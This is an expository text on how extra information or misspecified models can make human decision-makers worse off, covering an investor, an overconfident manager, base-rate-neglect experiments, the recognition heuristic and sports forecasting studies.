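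The effect of a report also depends on the decision the investor faces. Suppose a fund's rules require her to hold equal amounts of both assets. Only the sum of her estimates affects her choice, and the report of the sum raises her payoff from 0.990 to nearly 1. In general, if the payoff depends on a single combination of the quantities, a correct report of that combination is safe. If the payoff depends on several combinations with different weights, the eigenvector method may fail, because Kornemann's proof weights errors in every direction equally.

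### Correcting the reading instead

The provider could instead teach the investor to interpret the sources she already has. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) models this kind of education. Its uneducated agents treat other people's actions as if they directly revealed what those people knew, and may overestimate how accurate that knowledge was. Its educated agents take into account that people also copy one another.

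If the investor learns the true weights in both reports, she gets both returns right. But if she learns only that the report on asset 1 needs no adjustment, and still misreads the average, she estimates the returns at 1.00 and 0.75. Her squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.0625 because, as with the patient, she has corrected only one of two offsetting errors.

*Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) finds that a partial correction can also backfire when the agent has to learn how noisy its sources are. In its model, a manager predicts employees' productivity using familiar and unfamiliar raters. The manager is certain but wrong about the bias of some familiar raters. If he must also learn how noisy the ratings are, his mistake makes them look noisier, so he relies on them less, which limits the damage. Correcting a misreading can remove this caution and increase the distortion.

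New sources don't help the manager in He and colleagues' paper either, because he learns their biases by comparing them with familiar sources. Suppose productivity and a familiar rater's errors each have a variance of 1, and the manager overestimates this rater's generosity to minority employees by 1 unit. In the long run, he underpredicts their productivity by 0.5 on average. If he adds a neutral rater with independent errors, he concludes that the new rater is too generous to these employees by 0.5 and discounts the new ratings by that amount. His average error stays at 0.5 however many unfamiliar raters he adds. Kornemann's agent, by contrast, already knows how to read the new source, so the source can correct some of the agent's error, but it can also shift the error elsewhere.

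### How much data it takes to do harm

Kornemann's results describe beliefs after unlimited data, but they carry over to large finite samples. In smaller samples, a new report also helps by reducing the effect of random noise. If the investor starts with almost no opinion about the returns, her expected squared error after t periods is about 0.040 + 5.64/t without the report of the sum and 0.070 + 2.13/t with it. The report therefore helps her on average for about the first 115 periods and hurts her after that. If she overstates the weights by only 1%, the harm takes about 51,000 periods to appear, or roughly 200 years with one report per trading day.

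The investor also never revises N. Once she has three reports, she can't explain them all, which might lead a more open-minded investor to question N. Kornemann points out that harmful information could then become useful in the long run by exposing the contradiction, while helpful information could lead an agent to keep a wrong model that she would otherwise have abandoned. Ko (2025), in *Persuasion in the Long Run*, studies receivers who can switch models. These receivers compare a sender's messages with an uninformative alternative and may stop trusting the messages if the evidence favours the alternative. In some cases, this makes full disclosure better for the sender than the messages that would work best on a single occasion.

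Full disclosure can also be the best policy for a well-meaning adviser. *Inform and persuade* (2026) analyses an expert who advises a biased agent, and finds that full disclosure is optimal even though better information can be harmful. Both can be true because a partial improvement can hurt even when complete information would be best. For example, the investor loses from a perfect report on asset 1 alone, but gains from perfect reports on both assets.

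The exact formulas also assume that the agent treats every report as a weighted sum of the unknowns plus normally distributed noise, and that its choices don't affect what it sees. The finding that harm is possible holds despite these restrictions, since a provider who can't rule out this simple setting can't rule out harm. But the restrictions leave open how often harm occurs. For the original investor, a report on about two thirds of all possible mixes of the two assets would be harmful if it were as precise as the one on the safe mix. However, Kornemann chose the investor's misreading to show harm, and offers no data on how real investors read their sources.

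## A manager who overrates himself and learns from results

The investor's choices had no effect on the reports she received. But many people learn from the results of their own actions, so a wrong belief changes what they do and therefore what evidence they see next. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, analyse someone who learns this way and overrates his own ability. When results disappoint him, he wrongly blames something else, as the investor did. He then acts on this new mistaken belief, which makes his results worse.

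### Blaming the conditions

A manager's output depends on his ability a, his effort e, and a condition b that he doesn't know, such as the strength of demand:

average output = a + b − (e − b)²/2

Strong demand raises output directly and also raises the best level of effort. Output is highest when effort equals b, and it falls if the manager does too little or too much. Random noise also raises or lowers output each period. The manager sees only his output, not how much he lost by choosing the wrong effort.

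Suppose the manager's ability is 1 and b is 2, so the best effort is 2 and yields 3 on average. He knows the formula, but he is certain that his ability is 1.32. His best guess about b is correct, though he isn't sure of it, so he chooses an effort of 2. Overrating himself doesn't reduce his output at this point, because the best effort doesn't depend on his ability.

However, he expects an output of 3.32 and gets 3. He never doubts his ability, so he looks for a value of b that would explain the shortfall:

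1.32 + b − (2 − b)²/2 = 3

The solution is about 1.72, which is too low by 0.28. He cuts his effort to match. Now he expects 1.32 + 1.72 = 3.04, but he gets only 2.96, because he has moved away from the right effort. He blames b for this too. If he keeps to each level of effort for much longer than the one before, so that the latest results dominate, his estimates develop like this:

| Effort | Output he expects | Output he gets | His new estimate of b |
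|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 3.320 | 3.000 | 1.72 |
| 1.72 | 3.039 | 2.961 | 1.64 |
| 1.64 | 2.964 | 2.936 | 1.62 |
| 1.62 | 2.937 | 2.927 | 1.61 |
| 1.60, in the long run | 2.920 | 2.920 | 1.60 |

He stops when his expectations match his results. If x is the amount by which he underestimates b, this happens when

x = 0.32 + x²/2

His estimate has to be low enough to account for both the 0.32 of ability he lacks and the output he loses by choosing the wrong effort. The solution is 0.40, so he loses 0.08 per period. Without feedback he would have kept his effort at 2 and lost nothing. He would still have welcomed the feedback, because in his model it can only improve his estimate of b.

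If someone else fixed his effort at 2, he would still come to believe that b is 1.72, but the belief would do no harm. It could even help, because he would now predict his output correctly and could compare his job sensibly with others.

When he chooses his own effort, learning can also lead him to leave a good job. Suppose another job would give him 2.95. At first he expects 3.32 from his current job, so he stays. Once he expects only 2.92, he leaves, although a manager with a realistic view of himself would stay and get 3. Heidhues and colleagues point out that an overconfident person may move from job to job like this, learning mostly about his circumstances and little about himself.

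### When his first guess is bad

The manager's estimate of b ends up at 1.60 wherever he starts, so feedback helps him if his first guess was off by more than 0.40. Suppose he starts at 1.4. Without feedback, he loses 0.6²/2 = 0.18 per period. With feedback, he expects 1.32 + 1.4 = 2.72 but gets 2.82, so he raises his estimate. As it approaches 1.60, his loss falls to 0.08 per period.

If he starts at 2.6, he also loses 0.18 without feedback and 0.08 in the long run. But if he learns gradually, his estimate passes through the correct value as it falls. He would do best to stop learning around that point, though he has no way to recognise it. If his first guess is correct, he does best with no feedback.

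### How far the error can grow

His loss grows faster than his overconfidence. If he overrates his ability by 0.18, he ends up underestimating b by 0.20 and loses 0.02 per period. If he overrates it by 0.48, he ends up underestimating b by 0.80 and loses 0.32 per period.

Making errors in effort more harmful leads the manager to choose a worse level of effort. If the loss from any given error were 50% larger, his estimate of b would end up too low by 0.53 instead of 0.40, and his loss would rise from 0.08 to 0.21. Each cut in effort would hurt his results more, so he would need a more pessimistic view of b to explain them.

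Each unit the manager takes off his estimate of b lowers the output he expects by one unit, and the process ends only because his actual output falls by less. Heidhues and colleagues therefore assume that an extra unit of error in effort always reduces output by less than one unit. The squared loss used here meets this condition only for errors below 1, so the loss must grow more slowly beyond that. Under this assumption, the final loss can be any multiple of his overconfidence. If each unit of error reduced output by close to 0.9 units, he would lose about nine times the amount by which he overrates himself.

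A manager who underrates himself does much less harm than one who overrates himself. Suppose he thinks his ability is 0.68. At an effort of 2 he expects 2.68 and gets 3, so he decides that b must be 2.40. He raises his effort to 2.40, expecting 3.08, but gets only 2.92. Unlike the manager who overrates himself, he moves back toward the truth when he is disappointed, and he settles at 2.28 with a loss of 0.04. His loss can never exceed the amount by which he underrates himself. If it did, he would be predicting better results than he was getting, because his estimate of b is too high.

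### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the *Berk–Nash equilibrium* in 2016 to describe the resting points of this kind of learning. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, set out its two conditions:

- The agent's action is best for it, given its belief.
- The agent believes only in hypotheses that have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, measured on the results that its action produces.

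For a fixed action, the second condition follows from Berk's result that belief settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth. When the agent chooses its own action, the closest hypothesis can change with that choice. At an effort of 2, the manager's closest hypothesis is that b is 1.72, but someone who believes this would not choose an effort of 2. An effort of 1.60 and a belief that b is 1.60 satisfy both conditions.

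The manager's divergence is zero at this point because he predicts the distribution of his output exactly. In other cases, even the best available hypothesis predicts imperfectly. The agent may also divide its time among several actions it thinks are equally good, and the divergence is then an average weighted by how often it takes each one.

With finitely many actions, at least one equilibrium always exists, but learning need not lead to one. Li and Oikonomou prove that, apart from some special cases, the frequencies of an agent's actions converge to an equilibrium if the agent has only two actions and considers only the current period. They also construct an example with more actions in which the frequencies never converge. Heidhues and colleagues show that the manager's estimate converges with probability one.

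### When learning corrects the mistake

The manager's overconfidence was harmless at first because the best effort depended only on b. Suppose it also rises by k for each unit of ability, so that

average output = a + b − (e − b − ka)²/2

He now starts with too much effort, because he thinks he has more ability than he does. When results disappoint him he cuts his effort, which is the right response up to a point. If he starts with the correct estimate of b, his losses are:

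| Value of k | Loss without feedback | Long-run loss with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0 |

When k is 1, only the total of a and b matters, as might happen if b were the ability of the manager's teammates and the best effort depended on the team's total ability. He still overrates himself by 0.32 and underrates them by 0.32, but he gets the total right and makes the best choice. Heidhues and colleagues prove that an agent's long-run action is best for every degree of overconfidence if and only if ability and the unknown condition affect its choice only through a single combined quantity like this. The manager's two errors can cancel because the data can't separate the two quantities, which statisticians usually count as a drawback.

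Learning is self-defeating if the best action depends much less on the manager's ability than on the unknown condition, or if the two affect it in opposite directions. Delegation is an example of the second case, because a manager should delegate less if he is more able and more if his subordinate is. An overconfident manager who is disappointed by his team's results concludes that his subordinate is weak, takes over more of the work, and gets worse results. Heidhues and colleagues compare this with Jean-François Manzoni and Jean-Louis Barsoux's "set-up-to-fail syndrome", in which closer control reduces a subordinate's motivation and so seems to justify still closer control. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but doesn't show that overconfidence starts the process in real firms.

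Another assumption of the model is that the manager never lowers his opinion of himself. Heidhues and colleagues show that he can reach the same position even if he starts out not knowing his ability, as long as he overestimates his own contribution. Suppose that each period he observes his output and a measure of how much more he contributed than his circumstances did. If he unknowingly inflates that measure by 0.64, he comes to overrate his ability by 0.32 and to underestimate b as before. Heidhues and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly in which husbands and wives each estimated their share of the household chores, and the two shares typically added up to more than 100%.

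### What makes an agent drop a wrong model

Once the manager settles at an effort of 1.60, his results give him no reason to doubt himself. His average output matches what he expects, and the variation around it looks like the noise he expects.

He would find the error if he varied his effort. At an effort of 2, he expects an output of 2.84 but would get 3. No single value of b fits both results if his ability is 1.32, because the output at an effort of 1.60 implies a b of 1.60 and the output at 2 implies 1.72. But he expects that trying an effort of 2 would lower his output by 0.08 per period and teach him nothing new.

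Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that acts on one model while comparing it with a rival. The agent switches when the results so far are more probable under the rival model than under its current one by more than a fixed factor greater than 1. It may later switch back.

Ba shows that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival, including the true model, if it has a resting point where it predicts the results exactly and where an agent using only that model could settle for good. Whether it does survive depends on where the agent starts. The model fits the results from the beginning if the agent starts close to the resting point, but some rival will displace it if the agent starts with a more open mind.

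The manager's starting point affects how much evidence he produces against his own model. While he keeps his effort at 2, his model with b at 1.72 explains the results as well as the true model does. When he cuts his effort to 1.72, his model predicts 3.04, but the true model correctly predicts 2.96. Each change of effort adds evidence against his model until his effort settles. If he had started with an estimate near 1.60, he would have produced almost no such evidence.

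According to Ba, overconfidence is therefore more likely to last than underconfidence, because an overconfident person's results reinforce his view of his circumstances, while an underconfident person's results undermine it. Extreme pessimism about the stock market should likewise outlast extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market and see nothing that contradicts them, while optimists trade and learn the returns. Considering more rival models does not always protect the agent. If there is no limit on their number, one may fit the noise by luck, and the agent may abandon even a true model.

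Rival models can also come from other people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Barron and Fries in which subjects saw ten data points and someone else's claim about when the process behind them had changed. The claim affected the subjects' predictions even when they knew the person making it had an incentive to mislead them.

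### Tests of the manager's problem

Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, tested the theory with an investment task that lasted 1,000 periods. Each subject had an ability score based on their rank in an IQ test, but did not learn the score. Average profit was

(ability + investment) × project quality − investment²/2

so the best investment equalled the project's quality, which subjects also did not know. About 34% of subjects were certain that their ability was higher than it was. As the theory predicts, the choices of these overconfident subjects got worse over time, and by the end they invested significantly too little compared with subjects whose models allowed for the truth.

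The theory also predicts that people do worse when their own choices determine the feedback. Özyılmaz compared subjects whose investments took effect at once with subjects who received feedback from a fixed investment, and found no such difference. The predicted difference can be small in this task. For example, a subject might have an ability of 40, be sure it is 60, and face a project of quality 50. She should eventually estimate the quality at 40.9 if her feedback comes from a fixed investment of 50, and at 40.0 if it comes from her own choices.

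Small effects are probably not the whole explanation, because the subjects who chose their own investments also deviated sharply from the theory's predictions. Overconfident subjects in both groups lowered their opinion of their ability. People who were certain of their ability level and used Bayes's rule could not do this. The drop was larger among those who chose for themselves, but not significantly.

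In another experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, subjects' beliefs became increasingly mistaken, as Heidhues and colleagues predict. Letting biased subjects experiment and gather new information did not help, and sometimes made things worse. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) gave subjects wrongly marked tests and measured what the subjects learned about the marker's accuracy. They found no effect among underconfident subjects, for whom the theory predicts only limited harm.

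Together these experiments support the claim that overconfident people misread their circumstances and act on the mistake. Their results conflict on whether choosing one's own actions makes the mistake worse, as it must for the manager's spiral to occur.

### People who learned more after being told less

In the manager's case, the feedback itself did the harm. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) found in *Mental Models and Learning* that true information given at the start can also do harm, by making people learn less from feedback that would help them.

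Their subjects judged projects, of which 15% were successes and 85% were failures. A test labelled each project correctly 80% of the time. After a positive test, the probability of success is

0.15 × 0.8 ÷ (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

Many people answer 80%, which is the accuracy of the test. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare successes are.

The researchers told one group of 64 students the 15% and 80% figures and gave another 64 the same task without them. Both groups then went through 200 rounds. In each round they learned how a new project had tested and whether it had succeeded, and a record of all past rounds stayed on the screen.

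A student who used Bayes's rule correctly could have answered 41% from the start with the figures, but only about 5% of the informed group gave the correct answers in round one. Some 56% gave the answers that ignore the base rate. The group without the figures could only guess at first, but ended up closer to the truth. The table shows the average stated probability of success after a positive test, which should be 41%, including the results of later versions with new subjects:

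| Version of the task | Knew the figures | Didn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 64% | 60% |
| Round 200 | 54% | 46% |
| Round 200, with past results already tallied | 44% | 41% |
| Round 200, after hearing that their first answer was wrong | 43% | |

After a negative test, where the correct answer is 4%, giving people the figures helped at first but hurt later. The informed group started at 22% and the other group at 39%. By round 100, the informed group was at 16% and the other group at 11%.

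The harm came from the informed students who began by ignoring the base rate. After 200 rounds, their average answer for a positive test was 15 percentage points higher than that of the students without the figures. The other informed students did as well as those without the figures. The informed students had no trouble learning once they heard that their first answer was wrong, so the problem seems to have been misplaced confidence.

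Confidence also made people pay less attention. In one version, subjects could lock in one answer for all remaining rounds, though this did not let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds of results, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Some of the informed subjects had a good reason to stop, since anyone who could use the figures properly needed less feedback.

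To separate the two effects, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning formula to the average answers. After n positive tests, the weight that a subject still puts on the first answer is

η ÷ (η + σn)

where η measures confidence in the first answer and σ is the share of the feedback that the subject takes in. They estimated η at 4.2 and σ at 0.10 for people who knew the figures, and 2.2 and 0.18 for people who didn't. A typical subject saw 59 positive tests in 200 rounds. By then the first answer still carried about 42% of the weight in the informed group, but only 17% in the uninformed group. If the informed group had paid as much attention as the uninformed one, the weight would have fallen to 28%, so confidence and inattention both mattered.

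Withholding the figures helped students with the original problem but not with the next one. After both groups had seen a summary of their earlier results, and nearly everyone had reached the right answers to the original problem, they faced a new problem with new figures, in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. On this problem, 25% of the students who had known the original figures ignored the base rate, compared with 47% of the others. Some of the informed students had evidently learned why their first answers were wrong, although their average answers to the new problem were still far from correct.

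Esponda and colleagues found a similar pattern in an online voting task with about 130 people in each group. Each subject and a computer voted for either a sure $6 or a risky option that paid $10 or nothing. Subjects got the risky option only if the computer also voted for it, which it did only when the option would pay $10. Voting for the risky option therefore never earned less than $6, but it looked like a gamble. In the last of 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted correctly, compared with 75% of those who didn't.

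The informed group had also been more confident in their first choice. When the researchers described the options in a deliberately complicated way, that group's confidence fell and the gap in correct votes nearly disappeared (70% and 73%). This supports their explanation that people keep making a mistake when the problem looks simple enough for them to feel sure of the answer.

Outside the laboratory, people can miss useful evidence for years because they don't pay attention to it. Esponda and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Indonesian seaweed farmers by Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein. The farmers persistently failed to plant pods of the best size. Their own harvests contained the evidence they needed, but they did not examine it in a way that would have shown them that size mattered.

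In two 2026 studies, people abandoned ideas more readily. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* describes people who thought aloud while working out the rules of unfamiliar games. In 144 recorded attempts, the researchers found 15 cases of a player accepting a false conclusion, 11 of which the player later corrected. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its end was enough.

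In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), 79 of 100 children began with the colour-matching rule they had been taught. Those who later gave it up most often did so after one or two attempts. But when the researchers tested which rule the children applied to new choices, 30 still went mainly by colour.

These studies did not measure whether extra information did harm, but they suggest that people drop a wrong idea more easily when they can try something else and see clearly whether it works. The manager, however, sees no reason to try a different level of effort. And while he is still learning, the gap between what he expects and what he gets soon shrinks to a few hundredths of a unit, which he has to distinguish from noise.

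## People who judge better when they know less

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), describe asking roughly a dozen Americans and Germans which city has the larger population, San Diego or San Antonio. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans did, although about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. In 2009 the BBC radio programme *More or Less* asked its listeners a similar question about Detroit and Milwaukee. In New York, 65% correctly chose Detroit, compared with 82% in London.

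The Germans' ignorance helped them because someone who has heard of San Diego but not San Antonio can guess that San Diego is bigger. People who have heard of both cities can't use recognition to choose between them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer use the term "recognition heuristic" for the rule of choosing the only one of two names that you recognise.

The rule works when people are more likely to have heard of larger things. For German cities, this seems to be because newspapers mention larger cities more often. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated at 0.70 with the city's population and at 0.79 with the share of 67 people in Chicago who recognised its name. Recognition correlated at 0.60 with population.

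### How accurate the rule is

Suppose a test covers every pair of N cities, and the person taking it recognises n of them. Her chance of a right answer depends on how many of the two names she knows:

- She recognises one name in n(N − n) pairs. She chooses it and is right with probability α, the *recognition validity*.
- She recognises neither name in (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2 pairs. She guesses and is right half the time.
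- She recognises both names in n(n − 1)/2 pairs. She uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability β, the *knowledge validity*.

Dividing each count by the total number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, gives its share of the test. If there are many cities and she recognises a share r of them, these shares are close to 2r(1 − r), (1 − r)² and r². Her expected accuracy is therefore

2r(1 − r)α + (1 − r)²/2 + r²β

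Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three Parisian sisters taking a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of them, the middle sister has heard of half, and the eldest has studied and knows every name. They set α at 0.8 and β at 0.6, which simplifies the formula to 0.5 + 0.6r − 0.5r²:

| Share of names recognised | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
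| 50% | 67.5% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 66% |
| All | 60% |

Accuracy is highest when a person recognises 60% of the cities. Recognising more than that lowers accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and recognising fewer lowers it by up to 18. The eldest sister, who recognises every city, does no better than someone who recognises only a fifth of them.

If α and β stay fixed and α is greater than β, a person who knows every name will judge less accurately than if she knew all but one. Learning the last name affects only the pairs that include it, and her accuracy on those pairs falls from α to β.

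The size of the loss depends on the gap between α and β. If β were 0.7, accuracy would peak at 72.5% and fall to 70% with full recognition. If β were 0.75, the loss would be less than one point.

### What the eldest sister has lost

Not having heard of a city is evidence that it is small. The eldest sister had this evidence before she studied, but she lost it as she learned the names. If she had kept a list of the half of the cities she already knew, she could still have used it. She would be right 80% of the time on the half of the pairs with one old name and one new one. If she is right 60% of the time on the rest, using her other knowledge, she would score 70%, which is higher than her middle sister's score.

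The sisters don't contradict Good's theorem, which compares an agent with the same agent plus a signal, whereas the eldest sister has gained some facts and lost another. She also doesn't have more information than the middle sister in Blackwell's sense, because nobody could work out from her knowledge which names the middle sister has never heard. Her knowledge is supraoptimal only in a loose sense, because the definition assumes that each larger amount of information contains the smaller ones.

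This can happen even when neither sister has a wrong model. The eldest may know exactly how reliable her knowledge is and make the best use of it, and still score lower because she has lost a useful cue.

### Tests with real people

In one experiment, 52 students at the University of Chicago judged which of two cities was larger, using pairs from the 22 largest American cities and pairs from the 22 largest German ones. They averaged 71.1% correct on the American cities and 71.4% on the German ones, of which they recognised about 12. The similarity is surprising, but the scores come from two different tests, so they don't show that the students would have done worse on German cities if they had known more of them.

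Goldstein and Gigerenzer also cite a 1997 study by Peter Ayton and Dilek Önkal, in which 50 Turkish and 54 British students forecast 32 English football matches. The Turkish students knew very little about the teams but got 63% right, compared with 66% for the British, so the British students' much greater knowledge helped by only three percentage points. When the Turkish students were familiar with one team and completely unfamiliar with the other, they chose the familiar one 95% of the time.

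The closest test of whether learning names can make one person's judgments worse over time used 16 residents of Munich. In four weekly sessions, they saw the names of large American cities and judged which of two was larger. In the first week, they also marked the cities they had already heard of. In the fourth week, they answered 100 questions repeated from the first, each pairing a city they had marked with one they had not. Their average accuracy on these questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%.

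That is a small drop in a small group, with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test, or about 0.09 on the more common two-sided test. But the group's choices changed as the explanation requires. They chose the unknown city 9.6% of the time in the first week and 17.2% of the time by the fourth, after the experiment had made its name familiar. If the city they had known from the start was the larger one in about three quarters of the pairs where they switched, switching would lower their accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the actual drop.

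Many of the Munich participants seem to have taken familiarity from the laboratory as a sign of a city's size. Given a city name they had first met in the experiment and a completely new one, they chose the one from the experiment as larger 74.3% of the time. If they had merely stopped using recognition, they would have had to guess or rely on other knowledge. Their model of why names become familiar was wrong because it did not include the experiment as a cause.

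A correction notice to Goldstein and Gigerenzer's article states that these studies overlap with ones the two researchers had already reported elsewhere, so they should be counted only once.

### Is recognition better than knowledge?

Whether α exceeds β depends on the subject and the person. For the Chicago students judging German cities, α was about 0.8 regardless of how many cities each student recognised. When tested on the 30 largest German cities, they were only somewhat better than chance at choosing between two they recognised, so the rule has a large advantage under these conditions.

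People know more about their own country, and they know some of it for certain. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculate that someone who knows the order of the three largest of the 22 American cities, and guesses on pairs that include none of them, gets 63% of the pairs right. Someone who knows the order of the top five gets 71%, about what the Chicago students scored.

A harder problem is that people who learn more names usually learn other things about the cities too. The sisters' example assumes β is 0.6 for both the middle and eldest sisters. If studying raised the eldest sister's β above 0.675, she would score higher than the middle sister. Good evidence for the effect therefore has to come from studies that allow α and β to change as people learn.

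Goldstein and Gigerenzer replied with a computer simulation. Their program learned the names of the 83 German cities one at a time, starting with those that the most Chicago students recognised, and took the full test after each one. In some versions it also learned facts about each city it recognised, such as whether it had a team in the top football league. With two such facts per city, the program scored lower when it had learned all 83 cities than when it had learned 23. With nine, the effect was much weaker, but the program's final score was still lower than 24 of its earlier scores.

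The simulation shows that the effect doesn't require α and β to stay constant. But the program always relied on recognition when it could, and it learned the names in order of fame. A real student working through an atlas might learn them in a different order.

### Do people ignore everything else?

Goldstein and Gigerenzer make the stronger claim that someone who recognises only one of the two names chooses it without considering any other information. In their first test, when 22 Chicago students recognised only one of two German cities, they chose it 90% of the time.

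Oppenheimer (2003) objects that this doesn't separate recognition from knowledge. Most people who recognise Berlin also know that it is one of Germany's largest cities, so almost any theory would predict that they choose it.

In another experiment, Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 21 students a reason to go against recognition. The students learned that 9 of the 30 largest German cities had top-league football teams, and that cities with teams were larger than cities without them in 78% of pairs. They also learned that four well-known cities had teams and four others did not. When they then had to choose between a recognised city without a team and a city they had never heard of, they chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases (92%).

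This looks like strong evidence that they ignored the football teams, but someone who used both cues would have made the same choice. Of the 22 cities the students had not been told about, 5 had teams. The unknown city therefore had a 5 in 22 chance of having one, and on this evidence alone the probability that it was larger is

5/22 × 0.78 + 17/22 × 0.5 = 0.56

A student who thinks recognition is right more than 56% of the time should still choose the recognised city. If recognition is right 80% of the time and the two cues are independent, the probability that the recognised city is larger is about 0.76.

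The Munich experiment is a better answer to Oppenheimer's objection. Participants had no reason to think the cities they had encountered in the laboratory were large, but they still preferred them to cities whose names were new to them. Recognition can therefore affect choices even when people know nothing about the cities' sizes, although this doesn't show that people ignore such knowledge when they have it.

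The less-is-more effect can occur whatever the answer to this question. It requires only that people judge more accurately when they recognise one name than when they recognise both, which they could do by combining recognition with other cues.

### Why the effect is hard to see in one person

Goldstein and Gigerenzer acknowledge that the effect is harder to demonstrate in real people than by proof or simulation, which they attribute to the definite knowledge people often have. Chance also makes the effect hard to detect. Suppose someone takes one 300-question test before learning more names and a second test afterwards. If her true accuracy is around 70%, luck alone typically shifts the difference between her scores by almost 4 points. A true loss of 2.5 points, as when α is 0.8 and β is 0.7, would be nearly impossible to detect.

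Averaging over people makes the pattern clearer. Of the 22 Chicago students, 16 had been tested on the 30 largest German cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer rescored these 16 on the 29 largest, then the 28 largest, and so on down to two. They used only which cities each student recognised to predict whether the group's accuracy would rise or fall at each step, and were right in 26 of 28 cases. This supports their account of where correct answers come from, but not the claim that any particular student knew too much.

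Pooling people's recognition can also produce useful forecasts. In *The wisdom of ignorant crowds* (2011), Herzog and Hertwig predicted that the team or player more people recognized would win. Across three football and two tennis tournaments, these predictions did about as well as official rankings. The results show that α can be high outside geography, but the study did not test whether learning more names would make anyone worse at forecasting.

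Cues other than recognition can also be worth following alone, though for a different reason. A person with too little data to estimate how much weight each cue deserves may do better by ignoring some of them.

### Basketball games with and without team names

*The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of games from a National Basketball Association season. Everyone saw the teams' winning records and the half-time score, and half of the participants also saw the teams' names.

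Seeing the teams' names made basketball fans' predictions less accurate, because the fans relied less on the statistics. One reason was that they tended to bet on more familiar teams against the odds. The names also made the fans more confident, and they believed that their predictions had improved. In an experiment with real bets, fans who saw the names earned less money but still thought the names had helped.

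Suppose the statistics give one team a 70% chance of winning, but a fan is more familiar with its opponent. Suppose also that familiarity does help predict the winner, and raises the opponent's odds by a fifth. The opponent's chance of winning is then 34%, so the fan should still pick the team with the better statistics. But if he believes that familiarity triples the odds, he puts the opponent's chance at 56% and picks it. In games like this, knowing the teams' names reduces his accuracy from 66% to 34%.

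The fans did worse because their model was wrong. It gave the names too much weight, much as the bettor who counted a weak report twice let it outweigh a stronger one. The fans still had the statistics, so one who gave the names the right weight could not have expected to do worse with them than without them. The fans' confidence also fits the earlier cases, because the perceived value of the names was positive while their actual value was negative.

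Later work supports parts of this account but does not repeat the comparison between games with and without names. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. That makes people overconfident, but it does not necessarily make their judgements worse.

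Theresa Kelly's *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants and 724 professional games. People who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting broader outcomes, such as who would win. The experiments varied what people thought about, not whether they saw team names. The results suggest that less useful considerations can crowd out better ones even when people receive no new facts.

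### Causal diagrams on familiar and unfamiliar topics

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested information meant to help people choose. In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, less time with friends, or less television. Some people saw only the question. Others also saw a short text or a diagram of the causes of weight gain, with arrows from each cause to its effects.

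Zheng and colleagues counted the healthy diet as correct. Without extra information, 88.8% chose it, but only 82.7% did so with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. A second question, about managing type 2 diabetes, gave the opposite result among people who didn't have the disease:

| Question and participants | No extra information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, first experiment | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
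| Weight, repeated with new participants | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people without it, repeated with new participants | 66.9% | | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 | 61.5% | | 50.0% |

In the repeat experiment, confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%. On the diabetes question, it raised the share from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without the disease. By contrast, the basketball fans became more confident as their judgments got worse, and so did many of the students who knew the base rate but ignored it.

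Zheng and colleagues suggest that people have trouble combining a diagram with what they already believe. People seem able to read diagrams in general, since about 80% of participants answered correctly with either a text or a diagram on made-up problems about switches, robots and aliens. People with experience of a topic spent as long on the questions as people without it, so they don't seem to have skipped the diagrams.

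The evidence that personal experience causes the harm is weaker. In the second experiment, only 23 participants had type 2 diabetes, and the fall in their accuracy from 61.5% to 50.0% could easily be due to chance. In a fourth experiment, which used a new diabetes question, accuracy among the 19 participants with the disease fell from 100% without extra information to 41.7% with a text or diagram. That difference is statistically significant, but Zheng and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory. Among people without diabetes, the extra information made no significant difference this time.

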